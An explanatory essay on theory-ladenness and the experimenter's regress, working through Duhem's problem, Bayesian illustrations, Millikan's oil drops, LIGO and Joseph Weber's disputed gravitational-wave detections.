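# Theory-ladenness of observation and the experimenter's regress in testing new scientific claims

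## How theory enters observation, and why new claims are hard to test

Theory-ladenness is the dependence of an observation, or of what people take it to show, on theoretical assumptions or concepts. Philosophers of science have argued about it since the middle of the twentieth century because scientists use experiments to choose between theories, and an experiment that assumes one of those theories seems a poor test of it. A related problem, the experimenter's regress, arises when nobody can tell whether an instrument works without already knowing what it should find. Neither problem causes much trouble in settled fields, but both become serious when the claim being tested is new.

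Suppose physicists build a detector for a kind of radiation that nobody has ever recorded. They run it for a year and detect nothing. The radiation may not exist, or the detector may have a faulty amplifier or be tuned to the wrong frequency. A cook can check a kitchen thermometer in boiling water, but nobody has a known source of the new radiation with which to check the detector. The physicists can rely only on their theory of the radiation to predict how a working detector would behave, and that theory is what they set out to test.

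### Four ways in which theory enters

The phrase "theory-laden" comes from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's 1958 writing on perception. He argued that Kepler, who believed that the Earth goes round the Sun, and Tycho Brahe, who believed the reverse, in one sense do not see the same thing when they look east at dawn. Norton (2025), in *The Terminal Obsession*, thinks Hanson confused two meanings of "see", since the same light reaches both men's eyes but they conceive of it differently. An experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Postman gives better evidence that expectation can change what people report. When briefly shown trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts, subjects reported ordinary ones, such as a red four of hearts. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) recounts that after enough exposures, the subjects noticed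 something was wrong and eventually described the cards correctly.

Theory also affects what observation words mean. A physicist who thinks of heat as a fluid called caloric and one who thinks of it as the motion of molecules can both write that the temperature rose by five degrees, but they will mean different things by it. Paul Feyerabend argued that an observation sentence gets its meaning from the theories connected with it. On his view, "mass" means one thing in classical physics and another in relativity, and two sufficiently different theories share no observation statement that could decide between them. Thomas Kuhn held that supporters of rival theories communicate only partially, since they have no neutral language in which to state what both theories imply. Norton accepts that no language is free of all theory, but replies that the two camps need only a description that avoids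 the terms in dispute. They can usually find one by going back to an earlier stage of the experiment, if its records were kept.

Observations made with instruments also depend on theories about how the instruments work. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of a 1906 book, Pierre Duhem observed that a physicist always works with two sets of apparatus, one made of glass and metal on the bench and a schematic one in the mind, and reasons about the schematic one. In the nineteenth century, for example, Hermann Helmholtz tried to measure the speed of an impulse along a nerve. The times were too short for anyone to perceive, so he arranged for an electric current to deflect a galvanometer needle while the impulse travelled, and he assumed that the deflection was proportional to how long the current had flowed. If that assumption is wrong, the needle still moves, but Helmholtz's reading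 does not measure how long the impulse took.

Finally, theory influences which data scientists collect and keep. On 16 April 1912, Robert Millikan was measuring the electron's charge by watching charged oil drops. He was satisfied with his second drop of the day and wrote "Publish" beside the data. Then he calculated the charge, found that it disagreed with his other values, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or his reason for leaving it out. Theory can also affect the selection before any measurement. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same swinging stone. The Aristotelian would record the stone's weight, the height it was raised to and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would record the radius, the angle and the time of each swing, so neither would have the figures the other needed.

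The older literature focuses most on perception, but perception is probably the least serious problem in a modern experiment, in which a detector records the data and a computer analyses them. The assumptions built into the instrument and the choice of data are harder to notice, and looking again does not correct them.

### Duhem's argument about failed predictions

Duhem's remark about instruments leads to a more general argument about what an experiment can refute. Let H be the hypothesis under test and O the observation that it predicts. H hardly ever implies O by itself. The physicist also needs a collection of auxiliary assumptions, A, about the apparatus, the surroundings and the rest of physics. So the prediction has the form

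(H and A) implies O.

If O does not occur, then H or some part of A is false, but logic alone cannot determine which.

Duhem's main example comes from optics. Franz Neumann had proposed that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarization. Otto Wiener deduced that, if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam striking a glass plate at 45 degrees would interfere with its own reflection to produce alternating dark and light bands parallel to the glass. Wiener ran the experiment, found no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But in deriving his prediction, Wiener had also assumed that light vibrates at right angles to the ray, that the average kinetic energy of the vibration measures the light's intensity, and that the darkening of a photographic plate tracks that intensity. Henri Poincaré pointed out that Wiener's result was compatible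 with Neumann's proposal if intensity was measured by average potential energy instead of kinetic energy.

Duhem made the same point about an experiment that many physicists had taken as final. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem agreed that this refuted Newton's system as a whole, but not the idea of projectiles, because the prediction also depended on assumptions about how water and air act on them. He thought that physicists who cared enough could have built a different projectile theory to fit Foucault's result. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer which organ is ill from the symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and inspect each wheel.

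This is sometimes read as a licence to save any hypothesis by blaming something else, but it does not follow that all the assumptions are equally doubtful. Duhem himself wrote that the physicist's conclusion is as good as his confidence in the other propositions he used. A small calculation with the silent detector makes this more exact. Let *h* be the probability, before the run, that the radiation reaches the detector, and *a* the probability that the detector responds to such radiation. Assume that these are independent, and that the detector stays silent unless both conditions hold. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

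P(radiation | silence) = *h*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *ha*).

If the prior probability of the radiation, *h*, is 0.5 and the probability that a well-tried detector works, *a*, is 0.95, a year without a signal lowers the probability of the radiation to about 0.05, and the physicists can reasonably abandon the hypothesis. If *a* is only 0.5, the probability of the radiation falls only to 0.33, and confidence in the detector also falls to 0.33. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a year without a signal can be nearly decisive in one laboratory and close to useless in another.

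New claims tend to be in the worse position. Nobody has much experience with the instrument, so *a* is low. The independence assumption is also likely to fail, because the designers used their theory of the radiation to work out what the detector should respond to. If that theory is wrong in its details, the radiation may well exist in a form the detector cannot register.

### Data and phenomena

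In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) distinguished data, the individual records that an experiment produces, from phenomena, the stable features of the world that scientists infer from the data. In their account, theories explain phenomena but usually not data. They argued that most of science does not fit the picture used so far, in which an experiment delivers one plain fact, O or "the observation", to compare with the theory.

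Their example is the statement that lead melts at 327 degrees Celsius, which a textbook might present as a simple report of observation. In a standard method, the experimenter puts finely powdered lead into a thin glass tube, fixes a temperature sensor to the outside, and reads the temperature when the tube changes colour, which happens as the lead begins to melt. The readings scatter even when the equipment works properly, because there is always a small gap between the lead and the sensor, nobody can catch the exact moment melting starts, and samples differ in purity.

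To get a melting point from the scattered readings, the experimenter has to assume that the causes of the variation act independently, are of roughly equal size, push the reading up as often as down, and add together. If so, and if no error shifts all the readings the same way, the readings will follow a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution and their mean will be a good estimate of the true value. The uncertainty of the mean is its standard error, *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the readings and *n* is their number. Twenty-five readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees would give a standard error of 0.1, and the experimenter would report something like 327.5 ± 0.1 degrees, though perhaps no single reading was 327.5. A theory of molecular structure can explain why lead melts at about that temperature, but it cannot explain why the fourth reading was 327.9.

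An experiment's *read-out* is the procedure that turns what happened into a stated result, and the lead example shows how much a read-out can contain. The silent detector has one too, because the output of a real detector is always a jittery line. "We found nothing" is a conclusion about that line, and it depends on what the physicists think noise looks like and what a signal would look like.

Critics say Bogen and Woodward draw the line between theory and data too sharply. *Making contact with observations* objects that they forgot Duhem's point that a theory does imply the data once it has suitable auxiliary assumptions, and uses the melting point of lead as one of its examples. This seems logically right, but the auxiliaries would have to cover the purity of each sample, the gap beside the sensor and the observer's reaction time, and no theory of lead supplies those. Each added auxiliary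 is also one more thing to blame when a prediction fails, so the objection makes Duhem's problem larger. Schindler (2011), in *Bogen and Woodward's data-phenomena distinction*, raises a different problem that is more worrying for new claims. Scientists may ignore data that look irrelevant from their theoretical perspective, and they may need the very theory under test to judge whether the data are reliable. If so, the theory affects which data they use before anyone has established a phenomenon for it to explain.

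### When theory does harm

Most philosophers of science no longer hope for observations that are free of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (current version of the entry, January 2026) treats theory-ladenness as general and often useful. Its example is a thermometer reading of a patient's temperature. The reading supports a claim about the patient only if an instrument of this kind, used in this way, indicates body temperature well enough. The claim depends on this assumption even if the nurse has never thought about it. Without the assumption, the recorded number is not evidence of anything. The entry questions whether such assumptions do any harm if they are correct.

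According to the entry, theory does harm when it settles the result regardless of what the world is like. A study of stumptail macaques comes close to this. The researcher wanted data on female orgasm, but he used the male's heart rate as the signal to start recording. He knew that the great majority of female orgasms in this species occur during sex among females, but he considered only the others important. Even with perfect equipment and a careful reading of the records, the data would have left out most of what he was supposedly studying.

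Theory-laden tests do not guarantee success. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) points out that the history of science contains many observations that went against the theories of the people who made them. It suggests that a test can be sound when the theories that support the observation are independent of the theory being tested. For instance, a doctor can use a thermometer to test a claim about infection without circular reasoning, because the thermometer depends on the physics of heat. A problem arises with inferential circularity, where scientists use a measurement as evidence for a theory they needed to make that measurement. Even then, one has to look at what the theory contributed before deciding that the test was worthless.

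Scientists judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they can learn what the correct result is only from a good instrument. The sociologist Harry Collins, who studied the disputes over Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors in the 1970s, called this circle the "experimenter's regress". In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) explains that repeating the experiment does not break the circle, because experiments depend on tacit knowledge, or skill that a written description does not convey, and critics can always doubt whether the second team had enough of it.

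AI systems add a further difficulty because they can propose hypotheses and design experiments using ideas that the people judging the results do not understand. Those people may still be able to check whether a predicted outcome occurs. The question is when that check justifies trust, and when recognising the outcome already requires the ideas they lack.

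## Finding out whether a test assumes what it tests

People who cannot follow the reasoning behind a claim can still ask whether the test of it could have counted against it. This takes some care, because nearly every measurement depends on theory somewhere and most of that dependence is harmless. The definition of inferential circularity in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2025) helps to identify the harmful cases. Inferential circularity occurs when scientists use the outcome of a measurement, M, as evidence for a theoretical assumption, T, that played a constitutive role in that measurement. Roughly, T is constitutive if the experimenters could not have got from the state of their instrument to M without it.

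On this definition, circularity depends on what people use the result for. Astrophysicists who model hot gas falling onto a black hole usually assume that the space and time around it have the geometry that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, gives for a rotating black hole. The assumption need not matter if they want to know whether magnetic fields are strong enough to disrupt the gas flow, but it matters a great deal if they use the same data and software to test whether general relativity describes black holes correctly.

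Doboszewski and Elder name two signs of trouble. One is that the assumptions rule out any conflicting result, or make such a result very unlikely whether or not they are true. The other is that there is no independent check, meaning no other way to get the result without relying on the assumption in doubt. They call the lack of a check only a potential problem, since the assumption may be correct. But if it is wrong, the experimenters may have no way to find and remove the bias.

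### A thermometer and an oil drop

The historian of physics Allan Franklin gave a simple example of a circular test, in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to find out whether substances expand as they get hotter. The thermometer works only because mercury expands when heated.

Suppose first that the substance under test is mercury itself. The maker of the thermometer has marked temperatures on the glass using the rule

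T = *a* + *bℓ*,

where *ℓ* is the length of the mercury column and *a* and *b* are constants, with *b* positive. The experimenter heats the bulb, writes down pairs of lengths and temperatures, and finds that a longer column always goes with a higher temperature. She would have found this whatever mercury does when heated. If mercury shrank, the column would get shorter and she would record a fall in temperature. All her points would still lie on the same rising line.

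Franklin's example, however, concerns the claim that all substances expand when heated, which an experimenter can refute with a mercury thermometer even though the instrument depends on the expansion of mercury. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, and she can discover this because the water level falls while the mercury rises. She cannot use the thermometer to discover a mistake about mercury itself. For that, Doboszewski and Elder suggest calibrating it against a different kind of thermometer. One based on the electrical resistance of a wire would work, since it does not use the expansion of mercury. Establishing reliable temperature scales in the first place was long and difficult work, though.

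James Woodward, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge as a contrasting example. Millikan assumed that charge comes in equal units, and this assumption helped motivate the experiment and gave him the vocabulary to describe it. Woodward argues that Millikan could still have found that charge does not come in units, or that the unit has no single stable value.

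The calculation for a single drop shows why. In simplified form, the experimenter times the drop as it falls through air at a steady speed *v*₁, then switches on an electric field of strength *E* and times it as it rises at a steady speed *v*₂. Air resistance is *k* times the speed, where *k* depends on the size of the drop and the viscosity of the air. During the fall, the drop's weight equals *kv*₁. During the rise, the electric force *qE* equals the weight plus *kv*₂. The charge on the drop is therefore

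*q* = *k*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)/*E*.

This formula does not require *q* to be a whole multiple of any fixed amount. If drops could carry any amount of charge, the calculated values would have spread out instead of clustering.

Whether a drop can count against Millikan's assumption also depends on how precisely its charge is measured. Suppose that earlier drops have fixed the size of the unit, *e*, and that the experimenter can usually measure a lightly charged drop to within 0.1*e*. If charge comes in units, perhaps 95 in 100 such drops will give a value within 0.1*e* of a whole multiple of *e*. If charge is continuous, only about 20 in 100 will, because values that close to a whole multiple make up a fifth of the range. But suppose the experimenter can measure a heavily charged drop only to within 0.5*e*. Every value lies within 0.5*e* of a whole multiple, so this drop will seem to fit the assumption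 even if the assumption is false.

Discarding data can do the same damage. An experimenter who threw out every drop that disagreed with the others would publish a consistent set whether or not charge came in units. Millikan omitted a drop in April 1912 without explanation. This does not show that he went this far, but it makes Woodward's point more secure for the apparatus than for the published results.

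### Comparing two probabilities

The general test is to compare the probability of the result if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem then takes a simple form:

odds on the claim after the result = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false).

The physicists in the earlier example, who built a detector for a new kind of radiation, use software that searches a year's record for pulses of the shape their theory predicts and reports a detection if it finds one. The following numbers are invented. On a lenient setting, the software reports a detection in 95 per cent of years if the radiation exists, but random noise sets it off in 90 per cent of years if the radiation does not exist. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. If the physicists initially gave the radiation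 a 0.5 probability of existing, a detection should raise this only to 0.51.

On a stricter setting, suppose the two figures are 90 per cent and 5 per cent. The ratio is then 0.90/0.05, or 18, and a detection should raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.95, or from 0.1 to about 0.67 for a surprising claim. The stricter setting is slightly worse at finding the radiation, but its detections are much better evidence, so someone who asked only how well the theory had predicted the result would choose the wrong setting.

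The lenient search is only partly circular. A year without a detection would have a probability of 0.05 if the radiation exists and 0.10 if it does not, so it would halve the odds that the radiation exists, but the physicists would rarely see such a year. When the mercury thermometer is used on mercury, the result has a probability of 1 whether or not the claim is true. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore 1, and repeating the experiment would not change it.

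The probability of the result if the claim is false is usually the hard one to estimate, because a claim can be false in many ways. Strictly, one has to list the alternatives, A₁, A₂ and so on, and average over them:

P(result | claim false) = Σ P(result | A*ᵢ*) × P(A*ᵢ* | claim false).

For the detector, the alternatives might include amplifier noise, stray cosmic rays, and some other radiation that nobody has thought of, and nobody can calculate how often that unknown radiation would trigger the software. People with different background beliefs will also weight the alternatives differently. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that such differences can make the same state of affairs serve as evidence for conflicting hypotheses, and one of her examples is the discovery of oxygen. Two laboratories can therefore agree completely about what the detector recorded and still disagree about the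 ratio.

The 5 per cent figure also needs an independent check. If it comes from a model of the noise that only makes sense if the new theory is right, even a ratio of 18 may be very weak evidence for the theory.

### Using a theory's concepts without assuming that it is true

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn, Feyerabend and Hanson argued that nobody can use empirical evidence to test a theory without being committed to that theory. If they were right, every test would be at least partly circular.

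Israel Scheffler answered this argument in his 1967 book *Science and Subjectivity* by distinguishing a scheme of categories from the hypotheses that people state with it. The scheme gives people a way to sort what they observe, but it does not determine which category the next item will fall into, or whether a given category will ever have any members. Someone with the categories "swan" and "white" can claim that all swans are white, and can use the same categories to report a swan that is not. Millikan's talk of units of charge would likewise have allowed him to report a drop with 3.4 units. A scientist may therefore need a theory's concepts to describe an outcome that the theory forbids.

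Kuhn and Feyerabend's best reply is that some statements both help define terms and make claims to be tested. Kuhn argued that students of Newtonian physics learn what "force" and "mass" mean partly by learning Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. If physicists then use this law to work out an object's mass, they can hardly use that mass to report an exception to the law. Categories can also limit which hypotheses people are able to consider. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets because they wander against the background of the stars, and took the Earth to be the body that the planets moved around. Sorting more objects into these categories could not have shown that the Earth was a planet, so astronomers needed new categories to discover it.

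This reply limits Scheffler's argument but does not defeat it, because it works only for statements that people use to decide how a term applies, such as the rule that a longer mercury column means a higher temperature. Most hypotheses are not like this. A physicist can accept the Newtonian concept of mass without deciding whether gravity weakens with the square or the cube of the distance. Anyone judging a test therefore has to ask whether the disputed claim helps give the read-out its meaning. If it does, they can often apply Norton's remedy in *Terminal obsession* by using a description that avoids the disputed term.

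Even assuming part of a disputed theory to be true, or false, can be harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ronald Laymon's analysis of the experiments in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They sent light along two arms at right angles and turned the apparatus, expecting the pattern of bright and dark fringes to move. To a good approximation, the expected shift, as a fraction of the distance between fringes, was

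*N* = 2*Lv*²/(*λc*²),

where *L* is the length of an arm, *v* the Earth's speed, *λ* the wavelength of the light and *c* the speed of light. With an arm of 11 metres, a speed of 30 kilometres per second and a wavelength of 550 nanometres, *N* is 0.4. They saw nothing like it. To save the aether, Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald proposed that bodies shrink slightly in the direction of their motion, by just enough to cancel the shift.

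Laymon argues that Michelson did not beg the question against this proposal when he assumed that the arms did not shrink. The proposed shrinkage is about five parts in a billion. Correcting *L* by that amount changes the expected shift of 0.4 by about two billionths of a fringe, which is too little to detect, but a difference of five parts in a billion *between* the two arms is enough to cancel the whole shift. The assumption therefore did not matter when Michelson measured an arm, though it would have decided the result if he had used it to compare the arms. Morley and Dayton Miller could also measure their arms as though no shrinkage occurred when they later tested the shrinkage proposal itself.

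Astronomers went further and assumed the whole of Newton's theory of gravity when they calculated the orbits of the planets. Doboszewski and Elder cite George Smith's argument that this procedure produced strong evidence for the theory, because astronomers kept finding small discrepancies and explaining them by adding the pull of further bodies. A discrepancy in the orbit of Uranus, for example, led them to Neptune. The procedure could also produce evidence against the theory, even though astronomers assumed it at every step. They found no additional planet to explain a small part of the motion of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity eventually accounted for.

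### How much general relativity a wave detector requires

Gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that general relativity predicts, look like a difficult case for Scheffler because it is hard to see how anyone could build a detector for them without relying on the theory. In *Schematizing the Observer and the Epistemic Content of Theories*, Curiel (2020) goes through the first detection, which the LIGO observatory in the United States made in 2015, and asks which part of the theory the scientists needed at each step.

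Curiel separates a theory's kinematics from its dynamics. The kinematics consists of the quantities the theory uses to describe a system and the relations among them that hold in every state. The dynamics governs how the system changes. In general relativity, the dynamics is the Einstein field equation, which relates the curvature of spacetime to the matter in it.

| Stage | What the scientists have to understand | Part of general relativity involved |
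|---|---|---|
| Building the instrument | How neighbouring parts of a solid body accelerate relative to each other, and what else could strain it | Kinematics, to connect this strain with a passing wave |
| Cleaning and combining the data | Noise, malfunctions, time stamps and statistics | Little, though some predicted waveforms help to separate signal from noise |
| Predicting the signal | How two black holes spiral together and merge | The field equation |
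| Comparing prediction and data | Expected errors and the rate of false alarms | Possibly the field equation, in estimating errors |
| Identifying the source | What kind of event could have produced the signal | The theory's wider conceptual framework |

The instrument has to respond to a tiny strain, and its builders have to exclude other causes, such as electromagnetic forces or passing trucks. An engineer who thought general relativity was false could understand these requirements, since the concept of strain comes from the mechanics of solid bodies. Curiel calls such concepts pre-theoretical, meaning only that they do not depend on general relativity. They still depend on mechanics, and reading the strain also requires optics.

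He concludes that the experiment is not theory-laden in any interesting sense, which seems too strong. He concedes that the experiment's layout has to respect the theory's dynamics as well as its kinematics, and that the analysts used theoretical models early on to separate signal from noise, although they ran further checks to control for this. Doboszewski and Elder regard the last stage as the most serious case of theory-ladenness they discuss, because the black holes' masses and spins can be inferred from the signal only by using a model based on general relativity.

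A narrower version of the argument holds up better. The comparison was a real test because the scientists could measure a strain without assuming the field equation, and that strain might not have matched the curve they had calculated from the equation. As Curiel also points out, a match does not rule out other theories of gravity that predict much the same curve.

### The designer, the operator and the judge

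Whether a test requires a new concept depends on a person's role in the test. The designer usually needs the concept most. When Heinrich Hertz set out to produce the electromagnetic waves that James Clerk Maxwell's theory predicted, he had Maxwell's equations. But according to Curiel, for most of the search he had little idea what apparatus would produce the waves, and even less idea what would detect them. He had to model one arrangement after another, using the theory to improve the apparatus and the apparatus to work out what the theory implied in practice. Curiel, unlike Collins, thinks this back-and-forth is necessary for scientific progress and involves no regress.

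An operator may need no theory at all to use an instrument. Curiel imagines someone who knows nothing about temperature, thermometers or soup. This person can still push a rod into a pot of soup, hold it there for a minute and write down the number at the other end. More complicated instruments require skill, but an operator can have that skill without knowing why their methods work. In 2017, a specialist in Chile had trouble with an instrument during observations by the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio observatories. The project's head, Shep Doeleman, advised taking the instrument's oscillators down to 1,000 metres above sea level for a few hours, but said he had no idea why that worked when the specialist asked.

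The judge needs more than that. The person measuring the soup might hold the thermometer with heated tongs, and would have no reason to report it if the instructions did not mention tongs. Curiel argues that no list of instructions could cover every such mishap. Only someone who understands both the instrument and what it measures can tell whether to trust the number.

The judge does not have to believe the claim under test. If she understands temperature, she can assess the reading without any opinion about whether the soup is hot enough. But when the claim is new, she has to know what else could cause the result, so that she can estimate how often it would occur if the claim were false. She also has to notice if the designer has built the claim into the read-out, which can be difficult if she does not know what the claim says.

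### A procedure for checking a test

A judge can look for circularity in three steps, preferably before the experiment begins.

1. **List the assumptions.** Follow the path from the object under study to the sentence in which the experimenters state their result. Write down what they assume about how the instrument responds, how they calibrated it, which records they keep and how the software processes them.

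2. **Mark the assumptions that belong to the claim.** These are the ones that people would lose their reason to believe if the claim turned out to be false. For the radiation detector, the predicted shape of the pulses is one of them, while the behaviour of the amplifier is not. Then replace each marked assumption with a plausible alternative and recalculate the result. If the result hardly changes, as with the length of Michelson's arms, the assumption is harmless at that point.

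3. **Ask what contrary result could have appeared.** Describe it as something the instrument would record, and check that the read-out would preserve it. The detector's software discards pulses of any other shape, so radiation with an unexpected shape would count as no radiation at all. Next, estimate how often the favourable result would occur if the claim were false. If nobody can describe a contrary result that would survive the read-out, the experimenters need to change the read-out or find an independent check before they count a success as evidence.

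## Judging a detector when nobody knows the right reading: Weber's gravitational-wave experiments

Unlike the physicists with the silent detector, Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, came to believe that his instrument was recording what he was looking for. He had built it in the 1960s to detect gravitational waves, which nobody had ever recorded. Other physicists built similar instruments and found nothing. They then had to decide which instruments were working, although nobody knew what a working one would show. Collins developed the idea of the experimenter's regress from this dispute. Allan Franklin, who proposed the example of the mercury thermometer, has argued since the 1990s that the physicists had good reasons for deciding against Weber.

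### How Weber looked for the waves

Weber's detectors were aluminium cylinders, or "bars", about a metre and a half long and weighing about one and a half tons. Logan explains the principle in *Gravitational waves*, a progress report from March 1973. A gravitational wave changes the distances between neighbouring pieces of matter, so a passing pulse would stretch and squeeze the bar and leave it ringing at its natural frequency of about 1,660 cycles per second. Crystals glued to the bar turned this strain into a voltage. Weber protected the bar from ground tremors and electrical disturbances, but he could not stop it vibrating with its own heat. At room temperature this vibration moves the ends of the bar by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ centimetres, less than the width of a proton, and he did not expect a wave to move them much further.

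A jump in one bar's output could therefore come from heat alone. Weber put a second bar at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, about 1,000 kilometres away. Heat shakes the two bars independently, while a wave travelling at the speed of light would reach both within a few thousandths of a second of each other. He chose a threshold for each output and counted a coincidence whenever both outputs crossed their thresholds at the same time.

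Some coincidences happen by chance. If each output crosses its threshold *n* times a day at random, and the analyst divides the day into *m* equal intervals, the expected number of chance coincidences is *n*²/*m* a day. In *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973) used intervals of a tenth of a second and set each threshold to give about 4,000 crossings a day. With 864,000 intervals in a day, the formula gives about 18.5 chance coincidences a day.

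Weber's group measured the rate of chance coincidences rather than relying on a formula for it. They shifted one detector's record against the other's by delays from a tenth of a second to 90 seconds, counting the coincidences at each delay. Chance should produce about the same number at every delay, while a wave should add to the count only at zero delay. In 27.5 days of data they counted 731 coincidences at zero delay, against an average of 538 at the other delays. The excess was 193, or about seven a day, which they reported as seven standard deviations.

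The time shifts let Weber estimate, without a theory of gravitational waves, how often the favourable result would occur if his claim were false. People testing new claims often lack such an estimate. But it covers only coincidences due to chance, and anything else that affected both records at once would also appear at zero delay. Weber brought the Argonne data to Maryland by telephone line and recorded both outputs in the same room, which Logan thought might be a serious weakness. Weber's group later ran separate recorders at the two sites and still found an excess of 139 coincidences in about 21 days, compared with 152 using the telephone line.

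Weber's first major claim was of 17 coincidences in three months, according to Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660‐Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* (1969). Physical Review Focus' *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves* recounts that in 1970 he claimed 311 in seven months, which seemed to come from the direction of the galactic centre. Their number rose and fell with the Earth's rotation relative to the stars, which takes about four minutes less than a solar day. Disturbances from traffic or industry should follow the solar day. James Levine, who built detectors at IBM with Richard Garwin, later said that this pattern did most to persuade him and others to try to repeat the experiment, as Franklin and Collins note in *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016).

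### Too much energy

Weber's waves carried too much energy. He estimated that a source at the centre of the galaxy, radiating equally in all directions, would have to turn about 1,000 solar masses into gravitational waves every year. Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees had calculated that a steady loss of more than about 70 solar masses a year would have other visible effects on the galaxy, and astronomers did not see them. Levine and Garwin (1975) argued in *Electronics for the IBM Gravity Wave Detector* that if Weber was right, much of the galaxy would disappear in about 10⁸ years, but all the other evidence suggested that it was about 10¹⁰ years old.

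This was a good reason to be suspicious, but it did not identify any fault in the bars. The calculation assumes a distant, long-lived source that radiates in all directions. Logan pointed out that the source might be closer, short-lived or highly directional, though nobody had a satisfactory model of one. In the Bayesian terms used for the silent detector, the energy problem lowers *h*, the prior probability that waves of this strength reach the Earth. A physicist who concluded from the energy problem that Weber's bars must be faulty would be judging the instrument by whether it gave the expected reading.

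### Why the replications did not settle it

By early 1973 more than a dozen groups had joined the search. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reported that Garwin and Levine had found no signals in 18 days at IBM, and Tony Tyson none in three months at Bell Labs. Weber had objected in January 1973 that nobody had repeated his experiment with similar or better equipment and data processing, and these results did not fully answer his objection. The first IBM bar had a tenth of the mass of Weber's, and Ronald Drever's bars in Glasgow had about a third. Tyson's bar was more than twice as heavy as Weber's, but it rang at 710 cycles per second, while Weber's rang at 1,660.

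Franklin counts six experiments that failed to find the waves. Collins points out that other physicists in the field criticised all but one of the six, so Weber was not alone in finding fault with his critics' work.

Collins published his analysis of the dispute in 1975 and named the experimenter's regress in 1985. His argument, as Collins later restated it, runs roughly as follows:

1. An experiment of this kind takes skill, and some of the skill is tacit knowledge that nobody can fully write down.
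2. Nobody can therefore establish that a team did the experiment properly just by reading its description or checking its procedure. The only reliable sign is that the team got the correct result.
3. The correct result is a detection if gravitational waves of detectable strength reach the Earth, and no detection if they do not.
4. Whether such waves reach the Earth is what the experiment is supposed to find out.
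5. Until people have settled this, they have no reliable way to tell a good experiment from a bad one.
6. A replication is another experiment of the same kind, so people can dispute its quality in the same way.

Replication alone therefore cannot prove whether the waves are real, and the argument about who did the experiment well can go on indefinitely. New claims face this problem because of the fourth premise. Someone who builds a laser to vaporise concrete does not face it, because everybody agrees on what success looks like.

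The second premise is the most doubtful, since physicists have other ways to check an instrument. But even someone who rejects it should accept a weaker version of the conclusion. Suppose that the waves exist and that each of six laboratories has an independent 0.5 probability of missing them. The probability that all six miss them is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016, so six failures would be strong evidence against the waves. Now suppose that there is also a 0.2 probability that all six laboratories share some fault that would hide the waves. The probability that all six fail becomes

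0.2 + 0.8 × 0.016 ≈ 0.21.

With these invented numbers, another hundred laboratories with the same possible fault could never bring the probability below 0.2. At that point, testing for the shared fault is much more useful than running a seventh experiment. Weber thought the fault was that his critics processed their signals in the wrong way.

### How the dispute ended

By about 1975 nearly every physicist except Weber had stopped believing in his waves. In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) asked how this could happen if the regress was real. He argued that the negative results were ambivalent, because a physicist who found nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to detect them. On Collins's account, the dispute closed when some physicists began to interpret such results in print as strong evidence against Weber. Garwin was the first to do so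 unambivalently, which seemed to prompt others to do the same.

At a conference in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1974, Garwin concluded that the Maryland group had published "no credible evidence at all" that it had detected gravitational radiation. David Douglass of the University of Rochester, who had found a mistake in Weber's analysis, told Inside Science that he and Weber were sitting in the front row when Garwin said he did not want to embarrass them in public and would sit down if one of them stood up and admitted to being wrong. Neither did, so Garwin gave his talk. According to Douglass, Garwin did this because Weber had once intended to retract his claim but never did.

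It is hard to measure how much difference this made. Franklin and Collins note that the published panel discussion on gravitational waves from a conference in Tel Aviv later that month is 56 pages long, and that Tyson's discussion of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of one page. This suggests that Garwin's detector was not at the centre of the debate, though Collins's claim is mainly about Garwin's rhetoric. A forceful speaker can also be right, so whether the physicists had good reasons depends on what Garwin and the others had found.

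### Errors in Weber's data

Garwin set out the case against Weber's claimed detection in a letter of December 1974, which Physics Today published with Weber's reply under the title *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. Most of his points concerned Weber's data rather than the failure of other detectors to find anything.

The most damaging problem was a programming error that Douglass had found. Weber's computer read the data in records of 1,000 tenth-of-a-second intervals. If the first detector crossed its threshold in the first or last interval of a record, the program wrongly counted this as coincident with the next crossing in the second detector, however much later it came. Douglass showed that this error had produced nearly all the excess coincidences on a four-day tape from June 1973, which was part of the data behind the seven-standard-deviation result. He wrote to Weber about it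 on 14 September 1973, three days before the paper came out. The paper mentions that a defective recorder might write spurious signals at the beginning or end of a block of data. Weber's group had looked for such signals and found none, but the error Douglass found was in the program.

Weber admitted the error and corrected it, but denied that it mattered. He said two other laboratories had made larger errors processing the same tape, that all the groups had reached reasonable agreement after 14 months, and that the corrected tape still showed eight events a day. He also said he had real-time counts and pen-and-ink records that did not depend on the program. Garwin was not persuaded, and nobody could settle the matter from the two letters alone.

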